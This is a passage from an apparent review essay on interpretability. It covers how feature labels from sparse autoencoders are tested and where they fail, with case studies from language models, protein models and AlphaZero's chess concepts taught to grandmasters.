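A label depends on the model if changing what the model has learned makes the label false, but changing the tools does not. Replacing the model's weights with random ones is a crude test because it removes everything the model has learned. Removing only one thing and predicting the result from the label would be more informative.

Bricken and colleagues think the base64 feature for digits makes digits less likely to come next because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits. Researchers could test this by training a second model with a tokenizer that keeps all digits separate, but with the same design, text and type of SAE. A feature for digits in base64 might still appear, since digits and letters would still be different tokens. But if the explanation is right, the feature should no longer make digits less likely to come next. If it still did, the explanation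 would be wrong, even if the label predicted well which text activates the feature.

The researchers would also need to repeat the test with several random starts and more than one SAE design. Agreement between random starts is not enough, because every ReLU SAE would fail to find a separate feature for lukewarm water. Finding a feature in every dictionary is not enough either, since a feature for the word "tasks" might appear in all of them even in a random network. The labels can use different words each time, as long as they predict the same changes in the model. For example, one SAE might find "blue" and "square" and another "blue square", and both sets of labels could correctly predict what the model will do without information about colour.

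## What goes wrong when labels are tested

A label can fail for several reasons, each needing a different remedy, even if the model is fully trained and everyone uses the same dictionary. The explainer may have chosen the wrong words, the dictionary may divide a concept oddly, the test may score bad labels too highly, or the human concept may not quite match what the model has learned.

Huang and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated a label as a claim that a neuron is active on all and only the text the label covers, and that it plays a part in how the model handles that subject. The test therefore measures precision, recall and causal effect. Precision is the share of active cases that fit the label, and corresponds to specificity in Bricken and colleagues' tests of their Arabic feature. Recall is the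 share of cases fitting the label that are active, and corresponds to sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, even the best-scoring labels had many errors and little or no causal effect.

### Letters near the start of a word

Spelling is a good subject for this kind of test because nobody disputes that "boat" starts with b. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on about 169,000 tokens. For each SAE and each letter, it considered the features active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and looked for the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

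Of the 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter, only 5% had a feature that roughly matched the letter, and none had an exact match. In 55% of pairs, the best-matching feature was active on almost all tokens that start with the letter (typically 97%). But it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter, so nearly two thirds of the tokens that activated it started with something else. Choosing the best-matching feature by a different rule still gave a rough match in only 5% of pairs.

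The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start. Every letter's feature was active on 25–90% of the tokens with the letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of those with it in neither first nor second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAE has learned something like "the letter near the start". This description is also only approximate, because the feature for b is active on "getBean" and "listBox", where the B starts a second word inside the token.

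The usual tests can hide the difference between "starts with b" and what the feature responds to. A language model wrote a rule for the b feature that scored 0.93 on tokens set aside for testing, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The second figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a feature is active on 3,000 of 150,000 tokens, and a label fits 90% of those 3,000 but also 3% of the rest:

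| Tokens tested | Active tokens that fit the label | Inactive tokens that fit the label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 active and 3,000 inactive | 2,700 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| All 150,000 | 2,700 | 4,410 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The label is the same in both rows. It is far too broad, but a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens includes few of the inactive tokens it wrongly covers. In Zhang and colleagues' own balanced test, the very broad description "contains the letter" scored 0.78, while "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. No description they tried typically scored above 0.65 on the whole vocabulary, which they recommend using to score labels.

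A drawback of that recommendation is that it gives "listBox" the same weight as "but". These figures may therefore understate how well "starts with b" predicts the feature's activity on ordinary prose and overstate how well it does on computer code.

The main fault here is in the human concept of a first letter. First letters matter to people who use dictionaries and alphabetical lists, and an explainer that has learned this will readily propose them as labels. The result supports the vocabulary argument for the projection view, because a familiar phrase hides where the model's distinction differs from ours. It does little to support the inexpressibility view, because "the letter near the start" is also English and nobody has shown that a more careful description would fail.

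### Exceptions that the dictionary creates

A dictionary can also divide a concept badly when the concept itself is clear. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues described features that seem to follow a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which other features are active instead. This is called feature absorption, and it can arise as follows:

1. Suppose the model's activation for "short" has one unit in a direction for words starting with s, and one unit in a separate direction for that particular word.
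2. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, but training can tilt the direction of the "short" feature until it includes the s direction as well. That feature can then rebuild both parts alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty just as a single "blue square" feature did.
3. The s feature is no longer needed on "short" and turns off there. It stays active on rarer words, such as "sextant", that have no feature of their own.

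TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but their training also favors turning off the s feature, because that frees one of the K places for another feature.

The label "words starting with s" fits every passage that activates the feature, so those passages give the explainer no evidence of an exception. The feature has perfect precision but imperfect recall for words starting with s, so a person who used it to find or suppress them would miss "short" without any warning.

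To detect absorption, researchers train a linear probe to recognize a token's first letter from the model's activation. They count a token as absorbed if the probe gets the letter right, the features chosen for that letter are inactive, and another active feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. Zhang and colleagues found that the absorption rate depends heavily on how many features may be active per token. In TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the rate was 22–32% with 20 to 40 active features per token. No TopK dictionary with 160 or more had a rate above 2.4%.

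Allowing more active features creates the opposite problem, though. These figures come from three of the TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 features:

| Active features per token | How often the letter's feature is active when a narrower one is | Precision of the letter's feature | Letters for which it covers at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.42 | 1.0 |
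| 640 | 99% | 0.16 | 8.9 |

With 40 active features, the label has too many exceptions. Almost no exceptions remain with 640, but the feature chosen for one letter covers at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The model is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the dictionary.

A feature that absorbs a letter's tokens usually also activates on tokens that start with other letters, so it isn't simply a narrower version of the letter's feature. In one dictionary of about 4,000 features, the s feature missed 682 tokens that start with s. Of these, 306 activated a feature for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all absorbing features overlap with the letter's feature in this partial way, and that about half of their tokens don't start with the letter.

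A feature can miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. The feature for b misses Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-", but no other feature absorbs them. The probe also does badly on tokens like these, so the model itself seems to encode their first letter only weakly. Here the dictionary reflects a limit of the model fairly well, and a label that mentioned the exception would be more accurate.

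The probe distinguishes the two cases. When the probe detects the letter in the activation but the s feature is off, the label "starts with s" correctly describes something in the model, but not the feature. This supports both the projection view's claim that labels depend on tools and the reporting view's claim that the model contains something a label can describe correctly.

Another bad division separates features that have similar effects on the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a pair of features in a small Pythia model, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Out of 316 activations of one and 57 of the other, only 7 coincided. Yet their dictionary directions were similar, and adding either direction to the activations made the model more likely to continue with "aim" in most of the 18 prompts tested. Labels based on activating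 text would make the two features look unrelated. Someone who turned one off to remove its effect might find that the other still produced that effect in different sentences.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for each of its 32 layers, and much of it worked. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Labels for regret, for list-making and for phrases like "would have" also fitted both the activating text and the effect of steering.

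A feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it is active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Researchers gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. Suppressing the feature had only made the word "coffin" less likely, and the concept was still available to the model.

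"The token 'coff'" therefore predicts both the activations and the steering result, while "references to coffee" predicts neither in full. The fault is in the second label's wording, since an explainer given mostly passages about coffee will naturally produce a label based on meaning rather than spelling. The feature's location might have made researchers suspicious, because layer 29 is close to the output, and Liu and Deng found that features there often promote a coherent set of tokens, including some that share only a spelling.

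Ronge and colleagues found the same thing with a feature labelled as about Morocco, which also responds to "morsel" and "morals". They think such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract interpretable features, because the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters. This objection is fair for the original labels, which treated a spelling pattern as a meaning. But the corrected label is easy to understand and describes what the feature responds to better than the old one did, so the correction supports the reporting view.

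Several labels can also be roughly right but fail to distinguish their features from one another. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit it especially well, such as "WiFi" for cafés, and compared how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms.

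The test was partly unfair to one of the five features, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Later checks showed that this feature is mainly active on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", and inactive on "coffee" alone, so a list of isolated terms was unlikely to activate it. A better label would be something like "what somebody drinks", but finding it required varying the context.

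*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where one label describes many features. It attributes the problem to the set of labels, not to the dictionary, because even a perfectly clean feature can share its description with others. Scoring each label separately can miss this. All five coffee labels could do well at separating coffee from football and still be useless to somebody choosing which feature to amplify. They could still be good enough for somebody filtering out all talk of coffee, who doesn't need to tell the five features apart. This dependence on the task fits the practice-relative view.

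Steering was also less predictable than one would expect from the labels. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature about coffee and health made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and by 8 the grammar began to break down. Amplifying a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, whatever the strength.

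These examples do not show that the three labels are wrong. The researchers printed one continuation per setting, sampled with some randomness, and almost any disturbance could turn "baseball" into "soccer" when the model is choosing between popular sports. Sampling many continuations per setting would show whether a strength of 1 made tennis more likely, even if it was not yet the top choice. But Ronge and colleagues are right that anyone relying on steering for safety needs to know the result in advance, and the label did not indicate which strength would work. They propose starting from a feature's effects on output and asking how reliably researchers can predict them.

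### High scores for poor labels

A label's score may be high because the test was easy. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. A scoring model given only the label "Socrates", or even an unrelated label such as "volcanoes", would then predict no activity and be right every time.

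Most pipelines avoid this by including active examples in the test, but an explainer can still raise a label's score by adding more triggers to it, even if the triggers have nothing in common. Suppose the test has 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Of the active ones, 90 mention Socrates and the other 10 mention Los Angeles, while the inactive ones mention neither. The label "Socrates" is right for 190 of the 200 passages, or 95%, and the label "Socrates or Los Angeles" is right for all of them.

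The longer label describes the feature better, so the test correctly scores it higher. But its perfect score does not show that the feature has a single meaning. Zhang and Wang note that successful predictions in their own test do not determine how many concepts a feature covers. They limit their explainer to 15 words, which leaves less room for lists but also rules out some accurate descriptions.

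A ranking test addresses another weakness of yes-or-no scoring, which ignores how strongly a feature is active. A language model sees the label and three examples, and ranks the examples from highest to lowest activity. Guessing would be right one time in six. A comparison of tests used 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and one that swapped high and middling activity. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, a test that predicts activity on a scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. The comparison favors the ranking test, because yes-or-no tests were not designed to detect this kind of error, but it shows that a label can score well on a yes-or-no test and still be wrong about how strongly the feature is active.

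An average over all features can also slightly overstate the quality of the labels a reader will meet most often. In the SAEs Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of all the activity on an input, but each dictionary had thousands of features, so an average gives those ten almost no weight. When they grouped features by share of activity, labels for the top quarter ranked examples correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and did not appear in every SAE design.

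*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that label scores vary mostly because of choices in the labelling pipeline. Asking a language model whether a description seems right does not guard against bad descriptions. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge whether the tokens that activate both features in a pair capture what the features have in common. Its answer was yes for 38% of the pairs whose shared tokens had a description that later tested well, and for 37% of the others.

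These faults are all in the test, and they support the projection view. If a score depends heavily on the examples, the scoring model and the permitted length, it partly measures the interpreter's methods.

### Correcting a label

Some newer methods use the feature's activity to revise labels instead of only scoring them. *SAEExplainer* trains a language model, the explainer, to write several candidate labels for a feature. A second model writes short texts that fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the model under study. If the texts for one candidate activate the feature strongly and those for another do not, the two labels become a training example of a better and a worse label. The researchers repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

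The main measure of success is whether texts written from a new label activate the feature. The results, in percent, cover two layers of each model, and the middle columns give the labels that Neuronpedia offers by default and those it obtained from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model and layer | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
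| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a stronger explainer. The dictionaries did not change, so poor wording must have caused many of the default labels to fail. But even the best method fails about half the time or more in most of these layers, and it is unclear from the scores whether better wording could fix the remaining failures. In the second layer of Gemma 2 9B, labels from Claude and from GPT-5 were slightly better than the new labels on one measure, describing the text that activates a feature.

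One feature in Gemma 2 9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about an HTML button, written to fit that label, did not activate the feature. The new label mentions the programming language Dart, its core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, a class called "Zone" and two other programming terms. A text written to fit the new label raised the feature's activity to 135.5, above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6.

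The new label is clearly better than the old one, but it is a list, and the test text mentions nearly everything on it. The high activity therefore does not show which items are necessary, and "Dart" alone might produce it. The training method does little to discourage such lists, because a candidate's score is the highest activity that any of its texts produces, so one successful item is enough. For the same reason, a label that named only Socrates could get a full score for the feature that also responds to Los Angeles. The method corrects labels that miss the feature altogether, but it does not directly reward finding every trigger or removing irrelevant items.

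*DECODE* presents a system for deciding which part of the process to repair. It combines labels from three explainers with three kinds of score, and a researcher sorts the features into five categories. One category is for features with good labels. Two are for faults in the dictionary, where one concept is divided arbitrarily between features or a feature's activity has no coherent pattern. The other two are for faults in the explainer, which may have missed a pattern in spelling or in context. A classifier trained on the researcher's decisions then sorts the remaining features. Three experts tried the system on a dictionary of 16,384 features.

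The "coff" feature would belong under missed spelling, and the "cup of" feature under missed context. Absorption is close to the category for arbitrary divisions, but no category covers a human concept that nearly fits a feature. If all three explainers wrote "starts with b" and the scores came from balanced samples, a researcher might well classify the label as "good". Explainers can agree because they share a bias, which is why the scheme also uses scores, but scores can miss the same errors.

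### What counts as a mistake

A researcher who finds that a feature labeled "references to coffee" is also active on "coffin" might change the label to "the token 'coff'". In doing so, the researcher assumes that the first label was mistaken. The activity on "coffin" is only a number, and it counts against the label because English speakers agree that the word doesn't refer to coffee and because the researcher treats the label as a prediction of where the feature is active. Someone who treated the label as a loose reminder of a few passages would have nothing to correct.

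Whether the label or the feature is at fault can depend on the standard used. When the s feature is inactive on "short", a researcher who wants labels to predict when features are active will say that the label "words starting with s" is wrong and needs an exception. A researcher who wants features to match what the model represents will cite the probe and say that the feature is wrong. Both can be right, but they should not use one score for both purposes, because adding the exception would improve the label's predictions without making the feature match what the model represents.

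The failures on "coffin" and "getBean", like the failure of "song titles" in the BERT study, show that these labels are not pure projections. To recognize such failures, researchers have to agree on how to apply the words in a label. People agree almost completely about spelling, so Zhang and colleagues could check about 169,000 tokens without asking anyone's opinion. To test Anthropic's label "theft rationalization", researchers would first have to agree on which excuses are rationalizations.

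## Whether people can learn to name what they could not

On the practice-relative view, some features may lack a good label only because no readers yet have the concepts or skills to use one. Such features should become easier to label as people learn more. Proteins and chess are good tests of this, because biochemists and grandmasters have large technical vocabularies and mostly agree on how to apply them. Neural networks in both fields can also learn from protein sequences or games against themselves, without human descriptions, so they might learn things that nobody has described.

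### Matching features to a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a model of this kind. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE has 10,240 features.

They took 433 concepts as labels from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed information about proteins. The concepts included kinds of binding site and structural pattern. They then compared where each feature was active with where the database records each concept. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

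Simon and Zou had to adjust the F1 score because many features are much narrower than the database's concepts. One feature is active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is only 0.011, which would give an F1 score of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This sensibly measures whether a feature detects the domain, but "tyrosine recombinase domain" is a loose label for a feature that is inactive on nearly all of it.

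Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any of the biological concepts, though hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. As with language models, matches with larger structures are therefore better evidence of learning than matches with single amino acids.

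### Features without a database entry

Fewer than 20% of the features matched anything in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each of 1,200 randomly sampled features, based on about 40 proteins and their database records. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature had matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Many features therefore lacked a match because the database had no category for them, even though biochemists had words to describe them.

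This test is easier than it sounds because Claude also had the database records of the new proteins, and it predicted only each feature's peak activity in a protein, not where the peak was. A description could do well by naming the right family of proteins. The sample also left out features that responded strongly to too few proteins.

The labels are of little use to readers outside biochemistry. Feature 939, for example, responds to a "metal ion binding residue in nudix box motif", which most readers won't understand. A biochemist can find the residue and check whether the surrounding sequence fits. Biochemists can also catch labels that only sound right, which a lay reader would have no reason to doubt. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, warns of descriptions that are coherent but false,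 such as one that mentions a motif at the end of the chain when the feature is also active at the beginning. The paper treats each label as a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

Some features may not fit any category that biologists have. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines two models of gene activity in single cells and reports that 41–55% of the features have no annotation from the databases it used. At least 95% of these unannotated features belong to groups that are active together and include annotated features. The paper presents this as evidence that most are not random noise, but notes that it does not make them biologically meaningful. For example, a feature that tracked sample quality might also be active alongside annotated features.

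Researchers can make features easier to name by changing the SAE, but the changed SAE may miss some features. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* penalizes a feature unless it has similar activity on at least one nearby amino acid, because motifs often involve neighbouring positions. The resulting features should look more like what biologists call motifs. But feature 939 is active on a single amino acid in each Nudix box, so this penalty would make an SAE less likely to learn it.

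### A mismatch that exposed a missing entry

Feature 939 also revealed a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had a Nudix annotation. The usual scoring counts the exception as a false positive, which lowers the feature's precision. Simon and Zou saw that the sequence around the active position closely resembled the annotated Nudix boxes. They then checked InterPro, another protein database, which lists a Nudix motif for that protein.

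Simon and Zou checked the apparent counterexample against InterPro, an independent source that could have contradicted them, so they did not just explain it away. But InterPro also relies heavily on recognizing patterns in sequences, so the check was not equivalent to a laboratory experiment. The case shows that a labelled feature can correct a database. It does not show people learning to name something new, because biologists already knew about Nudix boxes and the feature already had its label.

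Another feature responds to bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars. Swiss-Prot lists no binding sites for most of these enzymes, but it does for one, and those sites are right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou suggest that the other enzymes bind in the corresponding places, but say this still needs validation.

Other researchers also treat unexplained features as leads. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses features of protein models to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms, including features that predict a protein's properties but have no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies a model trained to predict how much heat nanobodies, small antibody fragments, can withstand. Suppose an unlabelled feature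 of such a model pointed to an amino acid that might stabilize nanobodies. Biologists could test this by replacing the amino acid and measuring whether the nanobody becomes less stable. If it did, the unlabelled feature would have led to a confirmed finding, and biologists would have a reason to name the pattern.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

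Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without using an SAE. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the search ranks some lines of play above others. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the ranking. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which every position in the preferred line scores higher than the matching position in a rejected line, or lower if the plan is to avoid something. The method favours directions that use few of the activation's numbers.

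For example, suppose an activation has three numbers. The preferred line gives (4, 1, 2) and then (3, 2, 5), and a rejected line gives (4, 3, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). The third number is higher in the preferred line both times, so it could represent a concept that AlphaZero's play increases. But the second number is lower both times, so it might instead represent something that AlphaZero's play reduces. A second rejected line with (4, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 3) rules this out, because its second number is lower than the preferred line's both times. Schut and colleagues compare each preferred line with several rejected ones to narrow the possibilities this way.

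The method produces many directions, some of which represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove these:

1. **Teachability.** They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in positions that illustrate the concept. The student trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
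2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild the concept's direction from the main patterns in the network's activations, once using AlphaZero's games and once using human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many patterns they used.

The paper reports that the first stage removed 97.6% of the concepts and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would remain after both.

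The researchers had some reason to expect novel concepts. In one late layer, the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while those for the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. By the same measure, the positions themselves did not vary more in AlphaZero's games. But more dimensions do not necessarily mean more concepts, so the researchers needed to find out whether people could learn anything from them.

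### Four grandmasters

The study's participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody named or explained the concepts to the players.

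| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the reported figures. This is still decent evidence that the players improved, but Schut and colleagues rightly call the study a proof of concept.

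It is less clear whether the players learned the particular concepts or only that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think it is less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. A control group of other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. If that group had done equally well, what the players learned would not have been specific to the concepts. The researchers made a similar comparison only for the student network, which learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random ones.

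A score based on AlphaZero's moves can also misjudge understanding. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a player who found the right pawn move in the first stage but missed the queen move in the plan behind it. In a later puzzle for the same concept, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless. Other players mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose a different one.

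Evidence from Go covers many more than four players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players have improved since superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking with traditional strategies. But this improvement does not show which concepts the players learned, or how much they memorized strong moves instead.

### Learning without a definition

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that in one continuation White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's play.

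Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrain the opponent, but they warn that this may not capture its depth. Much strong chess fits that description, so a reader who had only these words could hardly tell which positions call for the concept. If the player's improvement was real, the player learned something from the examples that the researchers' best label does not convey.

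This supports the practice-relative view's claim that people can articulate something by pointing to it. Pointing worked here because the players already knew so much chess. A beginner could look at the same positions and moves and learn almost nothing. The standard label score tests only the phrase, so it would not reflect what the grandmasters learned.

The grandmasters learned to make better choices, but the study does not show that they could say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They could explain particular moves. One remarked that a queen move stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn, and called a later pawn advance "not natural". Researchers could ask players who had improved to describe the concept, then give the description to other grandmasters without the examples. If the second group improved too, the description would be a usable label. Schut and colleagues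 think that a truly novel concept may need a new word, because people associate familiar words with familiar ideas.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They drew this distinction to explain why SAEs had done badly in some large comparisons but well in other studies. In one of these comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues knew in advance what they wanted to detect, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Across 113 such tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues point out that this is not surprising, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations.

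A result from genetics fits this explanation. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has an SAE feature associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* reports that the feature picks out prophages cleanly in some genomes but is noisy in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier built on the same model scored 0.680. The classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who already wants to find prophages, but the SAE produced its feature without anyone having to choose that concept first.

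Peng and colleagues' main example of discovery is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and uses a language model to label them. Researchers can then check each label by sorting the headlines by the concept it names, without using the feature again. If a feature for "surprise" misses some surprising headlines, this check can still show whether surprise attracts readers. Those misses would be a serious problem for anyone using the feature to detect surprise.

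However, Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense. A researcher may understand surprise but not know that it predicts clicks. The SAE then helps to find which familiar concept answers a question, and nobody has to learn new vocabulary. The method depends on familiar vocabulary, because a selected feature becomes a hypothesis only when a language model can describe it briefly. The AlphaZero study concerns concepts that are unknown in a stronger sense, but it did not use an SAE. SAEs have therefore shown more promise for finding where known concepts apply than for teaching people new ones, though some of the unexplained protein features could change that.

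### What a teachability filter removes

The AlphaZero results suggest that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but the eight improvements out of 13 are not an estimate of the share they can learn. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw a puzzle, including those that did not help the student network. Concepts that were hard to teach were therefore less likely to reach the players.

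The 97.6% of candidates that dropped out are not an estimate of the unteachable share either. Schut and colleagues attribute that loss to their rule for choosing a student that does not yet know the concept, and many of the candidates may have been trivial or useless. They also define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test whether something qualifies by passing it to another agent that can use it. A pattern that no agent could learn would therefore not count as a concept, so this method could never find an unteachable one.

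The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same kind of network as its teacher. It may be able to learn things that people cannot, and may be unable to use explanations that could help people, so the filter does not directly select concepts that people can learn. The five concepts on which players did not improve had all passed the filter. But those players had only a few examples and limited time, so their results do not show that people cannot learn the concepts.

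What people can learn from today's programs may also not predict what they can learn from later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a chess-playing neural network's concepts became less human-like as the network became more capable. This is one kind of model in one game, but Hewitt and colleagues predicted that such a gap between human and model concepts would widen.

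A fairer test would include candidates that the student network had failed to learn. Researchers would first have to show that each candidate does something useful in AlphaZero, so that grandmasters don't spend time studying noise. They could use a method from the preprint, which found that strengthening the directions for known strategic concepts improved AlphaZero's play on matching puzzles. If strengthening a rejected direction also improved its play, but grandmasters learned nothing from months of examples and discussion, that would be better evidence of a limit on what people can learn than any failed label.

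## Whether language models can read what people cannot

SAE labels, like the concepts in the AlphaZero study, are usually tested on a machine before a person sees them. Language models both write and score the labels, so whether a label counts as a success depends on whether machines can use it, regardless of whether people can.

These models learned English from text that people wrote, so they may extend the human practice of using labels, much as newly trained biochemists would. They may instead only imitate it, writing guesses that look like reports on activations. Or they may begin a practice of their own, in which some strings are informative to other models but mislead people. There is some evidence for each possibility.

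### Teaching a model a new word

The argument that human vocabulary is inadequate for machine concepts came with a proposal to add new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this proposal on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a token with its own list of numbers to the model's vocabulary and left the rest of the model unchanged. The list started as a copy of the one for an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single".

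They then put the new token into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", and paired each request with one response that showed the concept and one that did not. Training adjusted only the token's numbers, to make the first response more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the second. For one token, the responses that showed the concept averaged 1.2 sentences, while Gemma's usual responses averaged 42.9. After training on 2,100 examples, Gemma answered new questions containing the token in about two sentences, which closed 98% of that gap.

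Next, the researchers asked Gemma what each new word meant. Training had included no descriptions of the concepts, but Gemma explained the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized Gemma's replies to twelve such questions as a single instruction. To check this description, the researchers put it in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They did the same with one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each closed:

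| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
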